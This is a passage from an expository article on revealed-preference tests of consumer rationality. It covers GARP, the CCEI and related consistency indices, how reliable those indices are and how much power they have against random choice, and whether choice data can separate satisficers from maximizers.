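GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who makes one inconsistent choice in fifty trips fails it, as does one who fills her basket at random. Later purchases can add contradictions but never remove one, so a failure is less informative when the record is longer. Each person made 50 choices in the three-asset experiment in which only 20 of 154 people passed. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report in *GARP-EFM* that the same 154 people averaged 0.87 out of 1 on the most widely used measure of consistency, so many of those who failed came fairly close to passing.

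### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat proposed this measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), in the early 1970s. It ignores a comparison between two bundles unless the rejected one was cheaper by some margin. Pick a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count xᵢ as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if

pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e(pᵢ·xᵢ),

which means that xⱼ would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. With e = 1 this is the ordinary test. As *e* falls, comparisons drop out, and eventually no forbidden cycle remains. The CCEI is the highest *e* at which the purchases satisfy GARP.

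The fruit shopper in the earlier example bought 2 apples and 4 pears on Monday at prices (1, 2), and 4 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday at prices (2, 1). Each day she spent $10, and the other bundle would have cost $8. At e = 0.9 we treat her as having had $9 to spend. The other bundle would have left her with a dollar, so her choices still contradict each other. At e = 0.8 the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget on both days. GARP allows such ties, so the contradiction disappears and her CCEI is 0.8.

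The CCEI is easy to compute with a binary search, which Andrews describes. The search runs the GARP test at some *e*, raises *e* if the purchases pass and lowers it if they fail, and halves the remaining interval each time. Twenty tests give the CCEI to within a millionth, which takes about 2.5 million operations for 50 purchases.

### Three other indices

The Houtman-Maks index is based on the number of choices instead of money. It is the largest share of the purchases that together satisfy GARP, though some economists report the share left out. The fruit shopper scores 1/2, because either of her purchases is consistent on its own but the two together are not. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) notes that the index is NP-hard to compute (the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the record gets longer) and is also hard to approximate well.

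The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. On Monday the fruit shopper bought (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost $2 less. On Tuesday she bought (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost $2 less. A trader who charged her $2 for each swap would collect $4 and leave her with the fruit she started with. She spent $20 in total, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. For a longer cycle, we add up the savings she passed up at each step and divide by her total spending in the cycle.

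The usual summary is the mean over all cycles that violate GARP. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, reports that 25 purchases give more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, and that computing the exact mean is NP-hard. Most researchers therefore look only at short cycles. Kader instead draws random sets of cycles from which all the others can be built, and estimates the mean from those. For 396 inconsistent households in a supermarket dataset, the estimates took seconds and were close to the mean over cycles of up to four purchases.

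Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose an index that reflects both the number of violations and their seriousness. Their minimum cost index finds the least costly set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle. The cost of removing a comparison is the amount the shopper would have saved by taking the other bundle, and the index divides the total cost by everything she spent. For the fruit shopper, removing either comparison costs $2, so the index is 2/20 = 0.1. Computing this index is also NP-hard, but Kader points out that Demuynck and Rehbeck have rewritten both it and the Houtman-Maks index as integer programs, which standard software usually solves quickly.

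The four measures come apart more clearly when a record has several cycles. Kader gives an example with three purchases, costing 11, 9 and 15:

| Prices on occasion | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **11** (bought) | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | **9** (bought) | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** (bought) |

Purchases 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 2 and 3, and there is a cycle through all three. The money pump values of these cycles are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, with a mean of about 0.19. Purchase 2 is in every cycle, so dropping it leaves a consistent pair and the Houtman-Maks index is 2/3. The cheapest way to break all the cycles is to remove the comparisons of bundle 2 with bundle 1 (cost 2) and with bundle 3 (cost 1), which makes the minimum cost index 3/35, or about 0.09. The CCEI is 7/9, or about 0.78, and would be the same if the contradiction between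 purchases 1 and 2 were the only cycle.

### One cheap link

Suppose the fruit shopper buys 3.5 apples and 3 pears on Tuesday instead of 4 and 2. She still spends $10, and Monday's bundle would still have cost $8 that day. But her Tuesday bundle would have cost $9.50 on Monday, so she could have saved only 50 cents by buying it then.

Her CCEI rises to 0.95. Removing one link is enough to break a cycle, and the Monday comparison drops out as soon as *e* falls below 0.95. Tuesday's choice is as wasteful as before compared with Monday's bundle, but that no longer affects the CCEI. The money pump index includes both links, so it changes less, falling from 0.2 to (0.50 + 2)/20 = 0.125.

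The table continues the example. A high score indicates consistency on the first two indices and inconsistency on the last two.

| Tuesday's purchase | CCEI | Houtman-Maks | Money pump | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (3.5, 3) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (3⅓, 3⅓) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (3.3, 3.4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row the shopper violates GARP even though her CCEI is a perfect 1. Her Tuesday bundle would have cost exactly $10 on Monday, so Monday's choice shows that she likes (2, 4) at least as much as the Tuesday bundle. On Tuesday she could have bought (2, 4) for $8, so Tuesday's choice shows that she likes (2, 4) strictly less. But any reduction in Monday's budget, however small, makes the Tuesday bundle unaffordable and breaks the cycle. Every *e* below 1 therefore passes but 1 fails, so there is no highest passing *e*, and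 the CCEI is the limit that the passing values approach.

Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, separately for each choice, and the chooser always spends the whole budget and responds only to current prices and income. Round prices and whole units make exact ties much more likely. According to Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), Murphy and Banerjee argued from data that such cases are less rare than one might think.

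The money pump and Houtman-Maks indices detect the violation in the third row, but both jump when a tiny change in Tuesday's purchase, from the third row to the fourth, removes the violation. The CCEI, by contrast, changes smoothly with the quantities bought. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that the CCEI is continuous but "inaccurate", while the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but discontinuous.

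### Does a CCEI of 0.8 mean that 20% was wasted?

Echenique found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI, and most of them interpret a score of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of her income. He objects that this can't mean she could have reached the same utility with 20% less, since no utility function fits her choices. The score also doesn't always match what she could have saved on the same bundles. In his example with a CCEI of 0.8, the consumer spends 1 on each of two occasions, but would have spent only 1.3 in total if she had swapped the two bundles between occasions. She would have saved 35%, not 20%, and this saving is the money pump index.

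Polisson and Quah (2024) give a more careful interpretation in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the consumer could never have cut her spending by more than 20% and still been as well off. For the original fruit shopper, one such function is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of pears. Both of her bundles have a utility of 8, and she could not have reached 8 for less than $8 on either day.

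A score of 0.8 describes the consumer's worst purchase under the most charitable utility function. Any other function would also leave at least one purchase on which she could have saved 20%, or an amount arbitrarily close to that. The rest of her purchases might waste nothing, so one bad week can lower the score for a year of shopping to 0.8. Echenique accepts the cost-efficiency reading and recommends that applied papers adopt its wording. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and mention another reading, due to Paweł Dziewulski, in which the consumer can't tell similar bundles apart.

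Echenique's other objections concern comparisons between people. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two tastes, called Hyde and Jekyll. Hyde spends 10% of any budget on the first of two goods and Jekyll spends 90%. Prices alternate between two settings over ten periods. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods, while Bob alternates between Hyde and Jekyll. Bob's behaviour is far less stable, but both have a CCEI of 0.8, because a single inconsistency between a Hyde choice and a Jekyll choice determines the score.

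The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes Alice from Bob. Dropping Alice's one Jekyll purchase leaves nine consistent choices out of ten, while making Bob's choices consistent requires dropping half of them. The minimum cost index also distinguishes them, at 0.1 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. The mean money pump index over pairs of purchases is 0.3 for both, because it measures the average severity of the violations, not their number.

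The CCEI can even rank a less consistent person above a more consistent one. In an example with four goods, Echenique moves the two tastes further apart and the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5. He also objects to treating equal differences in the score as equal differences in rationality, as a linear regression does. A rise from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in behaviour from a rise from 0.8 to 0.85.

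Scores also depend on the budgets. For example, a person might switch between two tastes, spending 98% of the budget on the second of three goods under one and 98% on the third under the other. If the person chooses with the first taste at prices (1, 1, 0.1) and with the second at (1, 0.1, 1), the CCEI is about 0.2. If the second set of prices is instead (0.1, 1, 1), there is no violation. Simulating random choosers, the usual check on how demanding a set of budgets is, does not distinguish the two designs.

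Echenique recommends reporting several indices and explaining their strengths and weaknesses. No threshold has a strong justification. Varian suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons", by analogy with statistical significance.

### Do people have a stable score?

Economists have used these indices to grade people's decision-making and have related the grades to wealth, education and brain activity. Grading people this way makes sense only if someone who scores well on one test tends to score well on a similar test a month later.

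Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested the reliability of these measurements in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and a good measurement needs at least 0.75.

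In Nitsch and colleagues' main experiment, 148 people made hypothetical decisions about dividing money between themselves and their best friend at varying rates of exchange. Each person did 40 trials in each of three formats (a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles), then repeated them all. For the CCEI, the correlation between the first and second attempts ranged from 0.43 with the slider to 0.52 with the diagram. The correlation between formats was about 0.4. When 97 of the participants repeated the diagram trials about five months later, the correlation with their earlier scores was 0.51, about the same as within a single session. Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed five published datasets and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.50. The Houtman-Maks index was no more reliable overall.

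Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute the scores' low reliability to the participants being too alike. Most were highly consistent, which leaves little variation to measure. Predicting a person's score from an earlier one worked about half as well as guessing the average for everybody. Careless choice seems a less likely explanation, because with at least 20 trials, a person's repeated scores differed fairly little. Letting participants revise some of their choices didn't improve reliability, but it didn't make the choices more consistent either, so it may not have corrected many mistakes.

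The choice of index can affect an experiment's results. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* compared people's scores on two sets of choices. The correlation between the two scores was −0.03 for the CCEI and 0.02 for the money pump index, but 0.30 for the Houtman-Maks index and 0.35 for the minimum cost index, possibly because one extreme choice affects the last two indices less.

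### From the laboratory to the supermarket

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the same people's consistency scores in an experiment and in their grocery shopping. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and had two years of records of each person's spending on meat and vegetables. In the experiment, the customers made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

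The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But a customer's score in one setting didn't predict her score in the other. The rank correlation was −0.01 for the CCEI, and between −0.01 and 0.05 for the other three indices. The average correlation between indices within each setting was 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on which index is used.

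| Comparison of CCEI scores | People | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Risk, sharing and food tasks in one experiment | 302 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Different kinds of food in the supermarket | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different years in the supermarket | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The second row comes from another experiment, where the food task was to divide a budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on that task correlated at 0.31 with scores on the risk task, so the difference between food and money can't by itself explain the lack of correlation in the first row. Some of the agreement between tasks may come from habits suited to how the choices are shown on screen. Of the people who favoured the middle options in the risk task when the two prices were close, 45% did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20% of everyone else.

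Supermarket scores also have problems, because Chen and colleagues had to construct each month's budget from average prices, and customers' tastes shifted with the seasons and the time of day. When the researchers tested for more specific kinds of preference, the correlations within the supermarket data rose, but the correlation between supermarket and experimental scores stayed near zero.

Noisy measurement alone probably can't explain that. The reliability of the experimental score might be about 0.5, as in Nitsch and colleagues' work, and that of the supermarket score about 0.15, roughly its correlation from one pair of years to another. If both scores measured the same trait, the expected correlation would then be the square root of 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.27. With 1,055 people, a correlation of that size would have been hard to miss. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency involves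 several separate skills. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment.

A CCEI of 0.95 therefore describes a set of choices made at particular prices and in a particular format. Two people's scores can be compared only if they faced the same budgets and format, and calling the difference a trait also requires evidence that it recurs. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because errors in individual scores tend to average out. For this reason, Nitsch and colleagues suggest experiments that change the conditions for one group, for instance by adding time pressure, rather than looking for personal characteristics that go with a high score.

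## Could a chooser that optimizes nothing pass the test?

Suppose the fruit shopper has $10 on Monday, when apples cost $1 and pears $2, and $25 on Tuesday, when apples cost $2 and pears $1. Any bundle that uses up Tuesday's $25 would have cost at least $12.50 on Monday, which is more than she had. Her two purchases therefore cannot contradict each other, and she would get a perfect CCEI of 1 even if she chose by rolling dice.

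A pass is informative only if somebody who doesn't maximize a stable utility function would probably have failed. The probability of such a failure is the test's *power*, which depends on the budgets and on how the non-maximizer chooses. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that without some idea of the power, a pass may be a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes".

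### Budgets that cross

With two goods, a violation requires budget lines that cross or touch. Real households often face budget lines that do neither, because incomes tend to rise from year to year while relative prices change little, so this year's budget set may contain all of last year's. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, mention this as a reason GARP tests on annual data can be weak.

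Even when budgets cross, random choices may rarely violate GARP. If the fruit shopper has $10 on both days, her two budget lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears. To violate GARP, she must spend less than a third of her money on apples on Monday, when they are cheap, and less than a third on pears on Tuesday. If she divides her money at random, independently each day and with every split equally likely, each condition holds with probability 1/3. Both hold with probability 1/9, so she passes the test eight times out of nine.

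Whether the test can catch mistakes also depends on where the budget lines cross. Shoppers who make mistakes but always stay close to an even split never reach the parts of the two lines where a contradiction is possible. Andreoni and colleagues therefore judge a design by whether its budgets cross near the bundles people choose.

### Random shoppers also respond to prices

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that random shoppers, on average, buy less of something when its price goes up, just as people usually do. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that people are maximizing. Peck (2006) gives a short proof in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*. A shopper with income I spends a random fraction α of it on a good with price p, and the rest on a second good. She buys αI/p units of the first good. Over many trips her average purchase is ᾱI/p, where ᾱ is the average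 of α. If the price doubles and she keeps choosing the same way, her average purchase halves because the same money buys half as much.

Becker assumed that every point on the budget line was equally likely, but Peck shows that any distribution works as long as ᾱ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Her average purchases match those of someone who maximizes x^ᾱ · y^(1−ᾱ), where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. The averages therefore satisfy WARP, although her individual purchases may often violate it. In a passage quoted by the economics newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking, Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were irrational as well as "as if" they were rational, because the main evidence for rationality supports irrationality equally well.

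His argument affects how we should interpret the experiments on animals. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry's *GARP for Kids* summarizes studies in which rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. The experimenters set an animal's income by limiting the number of presses, and set prices by varying how much food a press delivered. After an animal had been on one budget for about two weeks, they changed the relative prices so that it could still just afford its old bundle. When a good became more expensive in this way, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons consumed less of it.

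An animal choosing at random would often pass as well. Suppose it used to eat 5 units of each of two foods, at one press per unit. One food now takes two presses per unit, and the allowance rises from 10 presses to 15, which is just enough for the old bundle. If the animal divides its presses at random, it eats less of that food, and so passes, whenever it spends fewer than 10 of the 15 presses on it, which happens two thirds of the time. The rats and pigeons passed more often than that, though the right benchmark depends on the budgets they faced. Harbaugh and colleagues regard the test as much less rigorous than those given to people.

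### Random choice as a benchmark

Becker's random shopper became the standard benchmark for GARP tests after Stephen Bronars used it in 1987 to measure their power. A computer generates thousands of artificial shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets as the real ones, and the test's power is the share of artificial shoppers who violate GARP.

These shoppers are less likely to pass the test when it includes more budgets. Suppose the fruit shopper makes *k* purchases at Monday's prices and *k* at Tuesday's, always with $10. She violates GARP when at least one purchase at each set of prices falls on the wrong side of the crossing. If she chooses at random, this happens with probability (1 − (2/3)ᵏ)².

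| Number of purchases | Random shoppers who violate GARP |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 97% |

The effect of adding goods is less predictable. Suppose the shop sells four kinds of fruit, two priced like the apples and two like the pears, and a random shopper is equally likely to divide her money among them in any way. The probability of a violation in two purchases falls from 11% to about 7%, and with eight kinds of fruit to 3%. With more goods, she tends to divide her money more evenly between the two price groups, and an exactly even split never violates GARP. But adding goods whose prices don't change leaves the probability at 11%, and a third good can also allow violations through longer chains of purchases.

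Andreoni and colleagues applied Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and someone else. In the other, which had more budgets, subjects traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. In the sharing experiment, random choosers violated GARP 75% of the time and actual subjects 9% of the time. In the gambling experiment, the rates were 91% and 44%.

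These figures depend on what counts as random. In another of Bronars's versions, the random choices vary around the average choice people made from each budget. Random choosers then violated GARP only 44% of the time in the sharing experiment, but still 86% in the gambling experiment.

Andreoni and colleagues also discuss a benchmark built from people's actual choices. For every budget, it gives each artificial shopper a choice that some real participant made. This shows whether participants chose close enough to where the budget lines cross for a mix of their choices to produce violations. But it can exaggerate the test's power, because an artificial shopper who combines the choices of an apple lover and a pear lover may be more erratic than anyone in the experiment. One remedy is to draw mainly from participants who made similar choices on the other budgets.

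### How often do people pass?

Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, and circled a favourite on each. They had time to change their minds, and then received the bundle they had chosen from one of the lists. Among the 7-year-olds, 26% had no violations, compared with 62% of the 11-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates. Only 2% of artificial participants built from other people's choices had no violations.

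The 7-year-olds who failed were far from random. On average, 4.3 of a 7-year-old's 11 choices conflicted with another choice, compared with 8.9 for choosers who picked each bundle with equal probability. Mathematics scores, available for 37 of the 11-year-olds, did not significantly predict consistency. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of 7-year-olds can choose rationally, because a more demanding test would have given a different figure.

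The tests in studies of adults vary widely in difficulty. Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight consumer goods, and one by Philippe Février and Michael Visser with six varieties of orange juice. The table also includes the children's results, the sharing experiment and two experiments from the previous sections: Chen and colleagues' study of supermarket customers and the three-asset experiment, for which Aguiar and Kashaev computed the scores.

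| Participants and task | Goods | Budgets | Satisfied GARP | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-year-olds, snacks | 2 | 11 | 26% | 0.93 |
| 11-year-olds, snacks | 2 | 11 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, snacks | 2 | 11 | 65% | 0.94 |
| 142 students, sharing money | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.998 |
| Orange juice experiment | 6 | 5 | 70% | – |
| 42 students, consumer goods | 8 | 10 | 43% | – |
| 1,055 supermarket customers, risky accounts | 2 | 22 | 28% | 0.941 |
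| 154 people, three assets | 3 | 50 | 13% | 0.870 |

Among the adult experiments with two goods, the pass rate falls from 91% with 8 budgets to 28% with 22. The people and tasks also differ, so the number of budgets can't explain all of the drop, but it must explain some of it. Eight choices form 28 pairs that might conflict and fifty form 1,225, so an occasional slip is much more likely to contradict another choice in the longer record. The studies with six and eight goods had few budgets, so it is hard to tell from the table how the extra goods affected the pass rate.

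The CCEI also needs a benchmark. In the sharing experiment, more than half of the random choosers scored at least 0.9, and their average was 0.88, slightly above the average for the 154 people in the three-asset experiment. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used 22 budgets, 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9. A score of 0.9 would therefore be strong evidence against random choice in Chen and colleagues' experiment but not in the sharing experiment. A representative panel of Dutch households averaged 0.881 in a study by Choi, Kariv and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite.

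### Subtracting the passes that chance would produce

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple way to combine the pass rate with the difficulty of the test. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain how Beatty and Crawford adapted it. Let *r* be the share of people who pass, and let *a* be the share of all possible choices that would pass. The measure of predictive success is

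r − a.

In practice, *a* is usually the share of random choosers who pass, which is 1 minus Bronars's power.

Suppose 95 of 100 shoppers satisfy GARP in the two-purchase fruit test, where 89% of random shoppers pass. Predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. In the ten-purchase test, only 25% of random shoppers pass, so if 60 of 100 real shoppers pass, predictive success is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Utility maximization does much better in the second test, despite the lower pass rate.

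The score is 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for the sharing experiment and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for the gambling experiment. If we use the artificial participants' 2% pass rate as *a*, the 7-year-olds score 0.24 and the undergraduates 0.63. A value near 0 means people pass about as often as random choosers, and a negative value means they pass less often. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and found that it could radically change conclusions about how well economic theory performs.

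Predictive success describes a group, so it can't show whether a particular shopper is choosing at random. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, designed a test that can. They take the proportions in which a shopper bought the goods on each occasion, shuffle these proportions among her budgets, and recompute the CCEI. If she pays no attention to prices, her real record should be no more consistent than the shuffled ones. In their example, a shopper with nine purchases has a CCEI of 0.984, and only 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders score as high. This rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at 1%. In their simulations, the test gets better at recognizing near-maximizers as the number of purchases or goods increases.

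Chen and colleagues ran this test on their 1,055 supermarket customers, whose average CCEI was almost the same in the experiment and in the shop. At the 5% level, the test distinguished 77% of them from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the shop.

The shuffling test can't distinguish a shopper who always buys two apples for every pear from a random chooser, even though her choices satisfy GARP at any prices. Her proportions are all identical, so shuffling them changes nothing.

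### Fixed rules that always pass

Buying in fixed proportions is one of several rules that guarantee a perfect score. The table shows what a shopper with $12 would buy under three such rules, with apples listed first. In the last column, *a* and *b* are the numbers of apples and pears.

| Rule | Apples $1, pears $2 | Apples $2, pears $1 | What the rule maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the same on each fruit | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | a × b |
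| Buy the same number of each | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | the smaller of a and b |
| Buy only the cheaper fruit | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | a + b |

To check the first rule, suppose she spends *s* dollars of her income *I* on apples and the rest on pears. The product of the quantities is *s*(*I* − *s*) divided by the product of the two prices, which is highest at *s* = *I*/2 whatever the prices are. For the second rule, extra units of one fruit cost money without raising the smaller quantity, so she does best with equal numbers. For the third, a dollar adds most to the total when she spends it on the cheaper fruit.

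Each of these functions is locally nonsatiated, so purchases that follow any one of the rules satisfy GARP, however many budgets the experimenter adds. A test can therefore have high power against random choice and still fail to detect a rule of this kind. With twenty purchases, 97% of random shoppers failed the fruit test, but somebody who splits her money evenly out of habit would pass even with a thousand.

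Some equally simple rules do fail. If the shopper buys only the more expensive fruit, she takes 6 pears at the first prices and 6 apples at the second. Each time the other bundle would have cost half as much, so her CCEI is 0.5. GARP tests whether some utility function could produce the same choices, regardless of how much thought went into them.

Harbaugh and colleagues tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as their standard of adult rationality. Most of the economists put everything into one good and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. Harbaugh and colleagues replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied revealed preference in class. Ordinary participants may also use rules, though they are less intent on passing the test. Chen and colleagues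 cite work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others, who found that people with consistent choices often follow rules of thumb that mimic utility functions.

Aguiar and Kashaev generated artificial consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP, to train a forecasting model. For each consumer, a program drew a random bundle from each of 50 three-good budgets in turn, and drew again whenever the bundle would have created a violation. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function rationalizes each finished record, but the program didn't use one to choose the bundles. After the model trained on 40,000 of these consumers, its error in predicting the next choice of the 154 real people fell by 31%.

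Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine the "as if" defence of utility maximization against the rival hypothesis of random choice. A demanding GARP test can give good grounds for rejecting random choice, but it does not show whether the chooser compared bundles, followed a habit or had a filter that removed contradictions.

The difference can matter when the items on offer change. Suppose two customers have always spent half their money on apples and half on pears. One maximizes the product of the two quantities and doesn't care what colour the apples are. The other spends the same amount on every item on the shelf. If the shop starts selling red and green apples separately, at the same price, the first customer still spends half her money on apples, but the second now spends two thirds.

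## Can choice data tell a satisficer from a maximizer?

When the shop changed its stock, the customer who spent the same amount on every item made choices that showed she wasn't maximizing a stable utility function. A satisficer can be harder to detect. She chooses the first option that meets her threshold, so her choice depends on the order in which she looks at the options. An ordinary record of menus and choices doesn't include that order.

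### Always looking in the same order

Suppose a shopper likes apples best, then pears, then quinces. Only apples and pears are good enough for her. She always looks for quinces first, then pears, then apples.

| Menu | What she does | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear, quince | Rejects the quince, takes the pear | Pear |
| Apple, pear | Takes the pear without looking at the apple | Pear |
| Pear, quince | Rejects the quince, takes the pear | Pear |
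| Apple, quince | Rejects the quince, takes the apple | Apple |

A maximizer who ranks pears above apples and apples above quinces would make the same four choices.

We can build such a ranking for any finite number of options by listing the satisfactory ones in the order she looks at them, followed by the unsatisfactory ones from best to worst. If a menu contains something satisfactory, she takes the first satisfactory option she reaches, which is the menu's highest-ranked option. Otherwise, she looks at everything and takes the best, which is again the highest-ranked. Her choices therefore always maximize this strict ranking. Conversely, a maximizer with a strict ranking chooses exactly like a satisficer whose threshold is so high that nothing meets it. So if the threshold and order of search are fixed, satisficing and maximizing can produce the same choice data.

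The ranking that fits her choices puts pears above apples, even though she prefers apples. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish "behavioral" preferences, which describe someone's choices, from "mental" preferences, which reflect what is good for that person. In one of their examples, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer may conclude that he thinks A is better, but he ignored the contents and took the file on top.

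The fitted ranking also predicts badly once the order of the options changes. If the shop moves its apples to the front, the shopper will start buying apples, even though neither the menu nor her tastes have changed.

### When the order can change

If a satisficer may look through the options in a different order each time, and nobody observes the order, any record of choices is consistent with satisficing. Suppose every fruit is good enough for her, so she takes whichever she sees first. Then whatever she chose, she could have chosen it because she saw it first. The person who took the apple from the full bowl, and the pear once the quince was gone, may have seen the apple first on one occasion and the pear first on the other.

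Dean (2017) notes in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, that satisficing makes the same predictions as maximization if the search order is always the same, and no predictions if the order can vary freely. Final choices therefore can't distinguish the two without a further assumption about how people search.

An analyst who knows the order of the options can learn more from the choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study choosers who meet their options in sequence, as job seekers do with offers. Someone with a strict ranking who considers the whole list picks the same option whatever the order. Our shopper takes the pear from the list "quince, pear, apple" but the apple when the list is reversed, so she doesn't always take her favourite.

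Someone who chooses apples or pears depending on which is listed first may still be a maximizer who is indifferent between them. Rubinstein and Salant consider rules that give the same result when the chooser splits a list into parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses among the winners. They prove that every such rule maximizes a ranking with ties and uses position to break them. In their version of satisficing, the ranking has two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. *Satisficing choice procedures* (Papi, 2012) gives conditions that characterize satisficing when the analyst can observe the search fully, partly or not at all.

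### The utility function a satisficer maximizes

We can write down a utility function that explains a satisficer's choices whatever order she looks in. Let u(x) be the utility of option x and u* her threshold, and define

v(x) = the smaller of u(x) and u*.

This is her utility function with a cap at the threshold. For the house seller who would accept $15,000, offers of $12,000 and $14,000 keep their values, while offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both count as $15,000. If any offer is satisfactory, the seller takes one with a capped value of $15,000, the maximum. If none is, the seller takes the highest offer. In both cases, the chosen offer has the highest capped value available. The order of search only determines which of several tied offers the seller takes.

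Simon's two-valued pay-off function gives $12,000 and $14,000 the same low value. The capped function gives $14,000 a higher value, as required if the seller takes the best offer when none is satisfactory.

Suppose an analyst could list every option the seller might take from each menu, depending on the order of the offers. Those lists would satisfy Arrow's condition, because they contain exactly the options with the highest capped value. So even with complete lists, the analyst couldn't tell whether the seller stopped looking after a $16,000 offer or considered every offer and saw no point in having more than $15,000.

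### A contradiction that needs no inconsistency

Capped utility can also explain the fruit shopper's purchases of 2 apples and 4 pears on Monday and 4 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday. Suppose she is content with any five pieces of fruit. Her utility is the smaller of *a* + *b* and 5, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of pears. Both bundles contain six pieces, so each gives her the maximum utility of 5. Her choices violate GARP and have a CCEI of 0.8, even though she maximized the same utility function on both days.

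Her purchases refute only the claim that she maximizes a locally nonsatiated function. The capped function isn't locally nonsatiated, because no bundle near (2, 4) is better than (2, 4). We can test the explanation if we fix the threshold at five beforehand, since it would fail if she bought four pieces when she could afford five. But if we may lower the threshold after seeing the purchases, we can explain anything, because all bundles have the same utility at a threshold of zero.

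How often a satisficer fails the test depends on how demanding she is. At Monday's prices, $10 buys between five and ten pieces of fruit, depending on the mix. Someone who needs only five pieces is therefore indifferent among all the ways of spending her $10. If she picks one at random each day, she violates GARP one time in nine, just like the random shopper.

A shopper who needs six pieces of fruit can buy at most four pears on Monday, when pears are the expensive fruit. She can contribute to a violation only by buying more than 3⅓ pears, the top sixth of her acceptable range. The same goes for apples on Tuesday.

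| Pieces of fruit she needs | Chance that her two purchases violate GARP |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 11% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 6⅔ or more | 0 |

A very demanding satisficer always passes this test, and a very undemanding one is indistinguishable from a random chooser.

Experimenters could look for satiation directly by letting people leave money unspent. Most budget experiments don't allow this, because participants must choose a point on the budget line (Dziewulski 2022, *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*). Sippel's experiment with eight consumer goods did allow it, and many participants didn't spend their whole budgets, even though they had an incentive to. They may have had enough, or the extra amounts may have been too small to notice.

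### Differences too small to notice

Duncan Luce modelled choosers of the latter kind in 1956. *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior* (van Rooij, 2011) recounts his best-known example, a coffee drinker much like the tea drinker who could taste a difference of two grains of sugar but not of one.

In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + ε,

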